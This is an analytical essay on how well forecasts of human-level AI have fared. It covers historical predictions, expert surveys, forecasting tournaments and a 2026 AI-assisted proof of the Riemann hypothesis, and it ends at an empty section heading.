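In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) argues that LLMs have refuted the idea, which many readers took from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference. He argues that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge, although nobody had to build self-reference into the networks, the chips or the training. He sets aside the instructions that tell a model its role, because the model can behave intelligently without them, and he regards feeding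 each generated word back into the model as ordinary feedback.

LLMs can still talk about themselves. Aaronson says they learned to do this the same way they learned to talk about Pokémon or plate tectonics, because a system that can predict text about anything can predict text about itself. He compares this to a computer, which can run a program that takes its own code as input. No engineer had to add that ability, because any machine that can run every program already has it. The reviewer in Physics World had made a similar objection to the 2007 book, arguing that a mind that can think about anything can think about itself, but something that refers to itself, like Gödel's statement, can't necessarily think about anything else.

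Aaronson anticipates the defense that a strange loop might emerge in an LLM during training, since Hofstadter never said that engineers would have to install one. Aaronson replies by asking whether anyone who hadn't grown up on Hofstadter's book would find this a useful way to think about LLMs. That is a fair question about usefulness, but it doesn't show that LLMs lack a strange loop. To find out, researchers would have to look inside a model for a lasting representation of itself that its actions change and that changes its actions in turn.

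Hofstadter's own paper weakens the defense. If today's LLMs have little model of themselves, as he says, then they write working software and help prove famous theorems without much of a strange loop. A defender could say that a faint loop is enough for this, or that the remaining human abilities need a stronger one. Either way, the lack of a rich self is no longer a good reason to expect slow progress in programming or mathematics.

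So the strange loop has failed as a recipe for building intelligent machines. That failure doesn't count against it as a theory of consciousness, which Aaronson accepts could be right. Hofstadter told Horgan in 2025 that he still thinks *I Am a Strange Loop* explains quite clearly what consciousness is.

### How far the reversal should move a forecast

Someone who found Hofstadter's old argument convincing should now revise their forecast substantially. Imagine a forecaster who thought it 60% likely that human-level AI requires a worked-out theory of analogy and the self, with a 5% chance of arrival by 2045 if it does and a 50% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50%, or 23%. If the success of LLMs cuts the 60% to 10%, the overall chance rises to 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 50%, or about 46%. Hofstadter's experience removes a reason to expect a long wait, but it doesn't support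 the 50% estimate, which accounts for nearly all of the new figure.

In that example, the LLMs provide most of the evidence, and Hofstadter's announcement adds little. He learned about them from their public performance, as everyone else did. Forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys shifted to dates thirteen years earlier over much the same period, so treating his change of mind as additional evidence would largely count the same models twice.

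One unusual merit of his testimony is that he didn't want his new forecast to be true. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* quotes an interview in which he said that he preferred a world where computers were "still very very stupid". Wishful thinking can't easily explain why he came to expect the opposite, though it may help explain why he expected human-level AI to take centuries for so long. Fear can distort a forecast too, and someone who has just been badly surprised may overcorrect.

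Hofstadter's reversal doesn't mean other skeptics have to change their minds. Brooks's doubts about robot hands have nothing to do with analogies or selves. The reversal is a bigger problem for Deutsch, because he also says that people must understand something about minds before they can build one, and Hofstadter's version of that claim has held up poorly. But Deutsch thinks the missing ingredient is the ability to create explanations, and an LLM that recognizes sour grapes hasn't yet explained anything new.

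## How earlier forecasts turned out

Hofstadter expected too little of chess programs, but some earlier forecasts were too optimistic. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. No program came close in 2000, though LLMs now do much better than that.

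### How common the early optimism was

Predictions like these have given AI a reputation for constant overpromising. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original sources and found that the optimism was real, but that people often exaggerate it.

In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and by 1970 he predicted about 1994. The expected wait had fallen from 20 years to 16 and then risen to 24, so it was longer in 1970 than it had been in 1959.

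Simon's most famous prediction is harder to interpret. He said in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But he also expected people to keep many jobs, including rough manual work and face-to-face services, because machines would have less of an advantage there. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. Simon does seem to have meant that machines would be able to do any human work, but not that they would do it all more cheaply than people, which HLMI also requires. Machines could not do all human work by 1980, so he was wrong on either reading.

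In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This was the boldest quotation of the period, but it may not be genuine, since Minsky denied having said it. The article also had errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI is better evidence about the field as a whole. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. No computer had reached that level by 2022, so only the last group was right. Simon's kind of optimism was therefore common in 1972 but not the majority view. It may have been more popular a decade earlier, since Muehlhauser thinks the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973.

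After that, few experts suggested they might soon see human-level AI. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser notes that a search for published forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive found only three from 1971 to 1992. The field spent about fifteen years, not seventy, promising human-level AI within the next twenty, and then became much more careful.

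The best-known early critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked the AI methods of the day in a 1965 report. Muehlhauser found the report largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, though he had expected weak arguments. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out how hard it would have been to foresee that Dreyfus would be right. By any reasonable standard, the scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, should have been more reliable than an outsider like him.

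Dreyfus's success gives today's critics only limited support, because a critic can understand exactly why current methods fail without knowing what the next ones will do. Dreyfus often wrote that a task was impossible for a digital computer when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. He was right about those methods, but his claim, taken literally, would also have ruled out LLMs, which run on digital computers.

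### Ninety-five dated predictions

The best-known study of past forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). The study used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, usually the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave even odds. Experts in AI or related fields made 62 of the 95, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33.

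The experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart, and their predictions did not differ visibly from those of non-experts. Of the 62 experts, 21 (34%) expected AI 16 to 25 years after the date of their prediction, as did 13 of the 33 non-experts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala suspect that the two groups were guessing in much the same way. But with samples this small, a real difference of 10 or even 15 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

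They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. For 55 of the predictions, they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12 of those 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the theory doesn't hold up.

Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and their waiting times looked much like those of the others. Armstrong and Sotala take this as a sign that newer predictions may suffer from the same errors. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed. A 1970 prediction that AI would take fifty years could not yet count as a failure. Also, if people keep predicting AI in about twenty years, one of them will eventually be right. A prediction made in 2010 that AI was 16 to 25 years away would give a date between 2026 and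 2035, a period that includes the dates Hassabis, Legg and Patel give now.

Muehlhauser's more basic objection is that the predictions come from too few circles. He classified 65 forecasts from the collection and found that 46 came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection worked with MIRI, a research institute whose co-founder belonged to the futurist set, and most of the interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. People with other contacts might have found quite different forecasts. If many of the experts and non-experts had been reading and arguing with one another, their similar answers are also weak evidence about expertise in general.

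Armstrong and Sotala's best argument, which doesn't depend on the data, is that nobody gets the feedback needed to develop good judgment about when human-level AI will arrive. People develop such judgment when they make similar decisions repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala add that people can estimate how long a job will take if it needs only effort, but not if it needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, whose age they took as a hint that a proof was probably not close. The proof came in 2026, and nothing known in 2012, when they wrote, would have pointed anyone to that year.

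### The milestones of 2016, ten years later

Forecasts of narrower achievements are easier to grade. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened by June 2023. He counted six milestones as earlier than predicted and six as later. The researchers' median date for the history essay, 2023, was exactly right. The only miss outside their 90% range was the video game Angry Birds, at which AI still couldn't beat the best human players.

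The count behind this even balance is a little generous. Alexander's two tables give different grades for transcribing speech and for building a 3D scene from a video. He counts both milestones as reached when grading the 2016 forecasts, but not when grading those from the 2022 repeat of the survey. Both are among the six early arrivals, so a stricter judge would count only four.

The 2022 respondents did far worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they predicted and none came later, and eight of the nine fell outside their 90% range. Some had already happened by the time of the survey. An AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, for instance, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected the milestones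 also barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match).

Alexander suspects that many respondents gave a number that sounded reasonable for a hard but solvable problem, and that the same number sounded reasonable in both years. The dates support this. In 2016, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly 2026, ten years away, and in 2022, 16 of the 32 were exactly 2027, five years away. It seems unlikely that half of such a varied list, from assembling Lego sets to imitating Taylor Swift, was really five years off. If people did answer this way, the 2016 panel was partly lucky, since progress happened to match its round numbers.

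Several milestones that were still open in 2023 now have clearer answers. The table adds these to some of Alexander's grades.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not yet |
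| Match the top students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | Almost certainly by 2026 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

Even the French towel-folding robot is slower than a person, so the laundry milestone is now five years overdue. The 2016 respondents expected theorem-proving to be the last of all 32 milestones, about 45 years after laundry, but it came forty years early and before laundry. Their median forecast put theorem-proving five years after HLMI, which is impossible if HLMI covers every task, though the two dates come from different calculations.

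Counting early and late milestones hides this pattern. In 2016, the respondents predicted dates between 2024 and 2026 for eleven other milestones that were still open in 2023. Grading those would change the count, but the respondents would still have badly misjudged which tasks were hard.

### The tournament that underestimated AI

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave probabilities, so their forecasts can be tested more precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests by mid-2025. The first three tests were MATH (mathematics competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was the International Mathematical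 Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI achieved.

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Brier score, a common way to grade such forecasts, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. On these four questions, the experts' forecasts average 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

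These four mistakes share a cause, however. LLMs improved faster than almost anyone expected, which raised all four results, so anyone who didn't foresee it was likely to be wrong every time. The four questions are also a selection of those with surprising outcomes. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

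The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so their low probabilities for AI don't come from a general habit of expecting too little. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 32 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

Individual participants also failed to beat two very simple methods, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such methods work well. Combining everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the combined forecast still did no better than extending the trend. This somewhat supports forecasters who extrapolate time horizons, at least over two or three years.

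AI may also be harder to forecast than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, of which 56 were about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical formula on both sets, but their lead on the AI questions was only about 70% as large. The AI questions may just have been more difficult.

### A 60% forecast that came true early

In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Murphy and colleagues note that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in the 25 years since the list appeared. AI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem around October 2026, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

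The experts gave this a 60% chance, and it happened. Their forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than a coin toss. One 60% prediction coming true isn't evidence that the experts were poorly calibrated or far too cautious. Six unrelated ones all coming true would be suspicious, because that should happen only about 5% of the time.

The timing is more awkward for the experts, since the first solution came a little over a year into a fifteen-year period. They didn't say how they would spread the 60% over those years. Suppose that the chance was the same every year. A forecaster who gives a probability *p* for the whole fifteen years then implies that the chance of success within the first *t* years is

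1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/15)

Over the first 15 months (*t* = 1.25), the median expert's 60% implies a chance of about 7%. For the quarter of experts who gave more than 81%, the implied chance is at least 13%, and for the quarter who gave less than 30%, it is at most 3%. Many experts probably expected the yearly chance to rise as AI improved, which would make all of these figures lower.

So the early success favors the most hopeful quarter over the most doubtful quarter by odds of at least four to one. That is useful evidence, but someone who already had strong reasons to side with the doubters shouldn't switch sides because of it. The second solution doesn't double the evidence, because both came within weeks of each other from the same generation of AI systems, and whatever made one possible probably helped with the other.

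### Forecasts of the time horizon

LEAP's median expert forecast an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's measure at the end of 2026, which was probably too low by a factor of two or three. Mythos Preview had almost reached 3.4 hours by May, though Naam reads its horizon from METR's chart as about 4 hours. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would be around 10 hours by December. Naam's comparisons imply that other forecasters, working from newer models' scores on a general index, put it at roughly 6 to 9 hours.

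Ajeya Cotra of METR made the same error with more information, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, Cotra had predicted that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. By early March, with ten months of the forecast period left, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative.

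Some of that jump may be noise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours, and the low end would mean almost no progress over the previous record. Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the range is so wide because METR needs tasks a model can't do in order to measure its limit, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest it had. METR (2026) had said in January that it was working on harder tasks.

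People who expect early arrival have made the opposite mistake. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on a standard coding test by August 2025, but a commenter under tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that the best models got about 75%. Another commenter noted that the scenario's fastest curve reached an 80% time horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5, released that August, reached only 25 minutes. The commenter took this as strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see how any model would close the gap that year. None did, but Mythos Preview came close to 4 hours about five months later. Progress has since fallen much further behind the scenario, which according to Naam had AI completing tasks of several months by late 2026.

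The measure may also overstate what AI can do at work. Naam calculates from data published by OpenAI and Google that their agents succeed 80% of the time only on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. By those figures, the LEAP panel's forecast of 3.4 hours looks much too high, but the panel was asked about METR's tasks, and for those its forecast was too low.

A forecast about the speed of AI research shows the same measurement problem. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to make research 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated about 2 times for Anthropic, but that estimate was very uncertain and covered the company's total progress, not only AI's contribution. Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending appears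 to explain much of the acceleration. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but it is still unclear by how much.

### Do short-range errors carry over?

A forecaster whose AI predictions have been too cautious for several years might reasonably move every date earlier, including the one for human-level AI. Cotra did something like this in 2022, moving a 2020 median forecast for AI that can do everything people can from 2052 to 2040. Alexander reports that Cotra made the change partly because GPT models were more impressive than expected, and partly because of a less demanding standard and corrected assumptions about the cost of computing.

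How far such a correction should go depends on the type of task. Forecasters have underestimated progress most in mathematics, programming and written tests, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. They have overestimated progress in physical skills, as with laundry, and Brooks found his own predictions about robots slightly too optimistic. Tasks that require judgment fall somewhere in between. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people. Results vary widely even within AI research. OpenAI found that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but at 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs a finished model.

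Human-level AI arrives only when machines have every ability its definition requires. A forecaster might expect machines to match people at office work by 2040 and at manual work by 2045, which puts human-level AI in 2045. If progress in mathematics and programming convinces this forecaster that office work will come in 2030 instead, the date for human-level AI stays at 2045 unless better software also speeds up robotics, which is possible but needs a separate argument. Under a definition that leaves out physical work, such as Hassabis's, the same progress moves the date from 2040 to 2030.

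Another approach would be to find the people with the best short-range record and adopt their long-range views. The tournament was partly designed to test this, and it found that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant, because the participants' scores were too similar to separate them well, and the long-range questions were about catastrophes rather than arrival dates. But nobody can yet identify a group whose short-range record justifies giving extra weight to its forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

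A poor record also doesn't show whether a forecast should be moved earlier or later. Alexander complains that people who expect AI late dismiss the forecasts as hype, people who expect it early dismiss them as complacency, and both use the same errors to support the date they already preferred. The old record would justify later dates and the recent one earlier dates, so together they are a better reason to widen a forecast's range than to move it.

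The tournament's next large set of answers is due in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

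## Where the positions part and what the evidence shows

Past forecasts don't support one camp over another, so the best evidence is what AI can and can't do now. The camps disagree about whether training alone can produce new explanations, whether success on tasks a computer can score carries over to open-ended work, and whether human-level AI has to handle the physical world.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

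The Riemann hypothesis limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any number *X*. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of *X*. For the primes below a trillion, the error would be about a million at most.

Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's argument for that version relies on counting roots. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 roots, and a triple root counts three times, so the polynomial can have triple roots at no more than four points. Finding repeated roots involves differentiating the polynomial, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation.

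Alpöge described how he and Claude got around this in a letter that Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The letter's timeline runs from October 6, 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, to November 16. Alpöge chose the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he identified the corresponding full-scale setting. This led to the idea of chaining theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, so that each link would partly serve the purpose of a repeated root. Claude suggested making the chain √*X* links long. Alpöge counts this among dozens of steps that amazed him, and writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),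 some of Claude's technical advances went beyond Alpöge's command of the mathematics.

Nobody could read the resulting 17 million lines of Lean, but shorter versions soon followed. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, cut the proof to 76,000 lines within five days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the basic argument in 15 steps. A central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. A positive whole number divisible by 1,024 can't be smaller than 1,024, much as a polynomial can't have more roots than its degree. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page account of the core of the proof on December 2.

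### Search or explanation?

Someone who agrees with Deutsch can accept all of this and still deny that Claude did anything creative. Riemann posed the problem in 1859, and its exact wording was already in Lean's library. Because Lean exposes any gap in a proof, a model can make any number of failed attempts and discard them. A person also chose the approach. On this view, Claude searched very well for something that other people had already specified.

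Some mathematicians' reactions support this reading. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

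These complaints are partly about the form in which Alpöge released the proof, and Holtz's account appeared only twelve days later. If the core of the argument fits in six pages, the search found more than a long list of correct steps. People wrote the short accounts, but they started from a proof that Claude had helped find and shorten, so it is less clear who created the explanation.

Someone else having posed the problem can't be decisive either. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem more than 350 years after Fermat stated it, and nobody denies that this took creativity. A long proof also requires many guesses that the original question doesn't specify, such as which objects to construct. Claude made guesses and Lean rejected the ones that failed, which looks a lot like Popper's account of conjecture and criticism. A Deutschian could reply that this criticism was very limited, because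 Lean checks only whether the steps are valid and not whether the ideas are illuminating.

The proof may contain a new idea. Understanding AI quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians were "pretty sure" a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Rubinstein's explanation seems to fit the second, since it links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions in a way that surprised people. Hindustan Times reports that the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found familiar ideas in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof but, at first glance, "completely different ingredients" in this one. His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the proof built theory and how much used existing techniques. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has an unfinished 900-page draft of a proof written without AI. If it holds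 up, the problem was already within reach of human mathematicians, and Claude's contribution was partly to solve it sooner.

When Anthropic set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis in August, Claude failed to prove it but found a different new result that nobody had requested. This goes slightly beyond solving a set problem, though Claude didn't choose the subject.

Mathematicians will have better evidence if the ideas in the proof turn out to be useful on problems they were not made for. In an early sign of this, the company Axiom Math announced on November 29 that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions, taking three results as given. A Deutschian would find it much harder to dismiss an AI that introduced a concept or question that mathematicians then adopted.

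### What a machine could work out from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that gets closer to Deutsch's question. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). Einstein completed the theory in 1915. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* that Hassabis calls a similar proposal the Einstein test. Hassabis describes true creativity as forming a new concept that doesn't just extrapolate from what people already know, and the article suggests that current models would probably fail the test.

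A 1911 cutoff is useful because Einstein was then only partway to general relativity. He had published special relativity and realized that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, but by only half the amount that general relativity gives. A system that gave the 1911 figure might only be repeating its training data. One that gave the correct figure, and also explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that had puzzled astronomers since 1859, would have found something new. Physicists already know the answer, so they could grade the result at once, which they couldn't do for a theory of quantum gravity.

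A fair test would be difficult to set up because a single modern footnote in an old text could give the answer away. There is also far less writing from before 1912 than developers normally use to train an LLM, so a failure might show only that the system had too little to learn from. A pass would therefore be much stronger evidence than a failure.

The wording of the request also matters, because choosing the problem was part of Einstein's achievement. Anyone who asks for a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity has already made that choice for the system. Researchers could run the test twice, once with the problem stated and once with only an instruction to improve physics. If a system passed only the first version, that would show that training can produce new explanations, but not that it can produce the motivation Deutsch thinks a general intelligence needs.

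Hassabis and Deutsch both think that today's AI lacks something essential to creativity. Hassabis suspects that it may require an understanding of the physical world that text can't provide, but he still expects AGI by late 2029. They differ mainly on whether developers can find what is missing by building and training systems, or someone first has to explain what creativity is.

### Choosing experiments and doing a job

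The proof came from a field in which a computer can check the answer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu on why success there might not carry over to other fields. Where there is no good information about the desired outcome, AI has to learn from how people act, so Acemoglu doesn't expect it to do better than they do. Of two trials from the autumn of 2026, one seems to support this view and the other seems to contradict it.

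*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn created eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The system under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, to work under the same conditions, but the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard.

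The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, Opus 5.5 would typically reach it in about 17. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be slight. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert.

Epoch AI instead tested models on tasks from its own work. *How close is AI to taking my job*, its report on a smaller trial, had explained the approach, which was to pick tasks people regularly do in their jobs, see how well AI does them, and repeat the exercise as AI improves. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch graded six recent models by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Claude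 Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Eight AI research problems made for the test | Tasks from Epoch's own work |
| Grading | By a program | By hand |
| Standard | Best human attempt on each problem | What Epoch expects of an employee |
| Result | Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing | No model met the standard on any task |

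The results are compatible because the trials measured different things. In TasteVal, the problem was already chosen and a program reported a score after each attempt. An employee at Epoch also has to work out which findings matter and recognize when work is good enough. The leading models' efficiency on TasteVal, meaning how soon they reach an expert's result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

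Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score on four of the problems. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell by a similar proportion. If Opus 5.5 also lost about half of its efficiency, it would drop from 2.3 times the experts' efficiency to roughly 1.1. With only four problems, the drops could be due to chance. The experts also never attempted the problems without a score and might have slowed down just as much, so the experiment can't show whether people keep an advantage under those conditions.

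The two trials found some of the same weaknesses. Epoch reports that models doing research reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest human participants first measured how much scores varied from run to run and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

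TasteVal shows no advantage in originality for either models or humans. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions had one either, so the result doesn't prove that LLMs can't invent. About 72% of the human submissions combined published methods, 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% changed a published method in some important way. Forty hours of computing may be too little for anyone to invent something, or such problems may not require invention.

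Other human evaluations of AI's work also show it behind but improving. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which human judges compare an AI's work with a paid professional's on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles greatly to work out what the user wants. That would help explain why Astra ties with Fable 5.2 on benchmarks but scored 17 points lower at Epoch.

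So success on checkable tasks only partly carries over to other tasks. Researchers could measure how much by giving people and models the same problems, with and without a score, and having judges grade the results without knowing who produced them. Epoch could also repeat its trial. If models meet its standard within a year or two, the gap was mostly a delay, and early forecasts for office work will look much more plausible. If benchmark scores keep rising but models still don't meet the standard, the LEAP experts' later dates will look more plausible.

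When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, the model's median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill at choosing experiments grows as fast in real AI research as it does on their eight problems.

### Does human-level AI need hands?

Many forecasts that seem to conflict could all be right if by mid-2029 an AI can do any cognitive task a person can, but in 2040 robots in practical use are still much clumsier than people.

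| Forecast | Outcome in this imagined future |
|---|---|
| Hassabis: AGI with the full cognitive range of the brain by late 2029 | Right |
| Brooks: robots in practical use still have "pathetic" dexterity in 2036 | Right |
| Marcus: no AGI this decade, if it must include physical skill | Right |
| Patel: AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Depends on whether surgery counts as a field |
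| AI researchers in 2023: even odds of HLMI by 2047 | Undecided in 2040 |

People have to choose whichever of these definitions suits their purpose, because no experiment can show which is correct. Someone planning for automated research needs to know when AI will be able to do cognitive work, while someone planning for care homes needs to know when machines will be able to lift a patient.

A narrow definition of AGI brings the date forward, but meeting it is a smaller achievement. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. The article notes that this definition excludes most jobs, because computer work is only part of them. AGI in this sense may arrive within months, but most employers would still need nearly all their staff.

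Brooks and his opponents disagree about more than definitions. He also predicted that, before 2050, no robot will understand people as well as a six-year-old does. An AI that could do any cognitive task by 2029 would surely understand people at least that well, and someone could connect it to a robot, however clumsy. Brooks would then be wrong about how well machines can understand people, though still right about robots' dexterity.

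They also disagree about whether better software will quickly lead to better robots. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Such a large gain between two versions of a general-purpose model counts against the idea that progress in software won't improve robotics. But a simulation doesn't resolve Brooks's complaint that robots lack a sense of touch. A better test would be to have real robot hands handle unfamiliar objects in strangers' homes. If success rates there rise as quickly as RoboDojo scores, cognitive and physical human-level AI may arrive only a few years apart.

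### Time frames and the burden of proof

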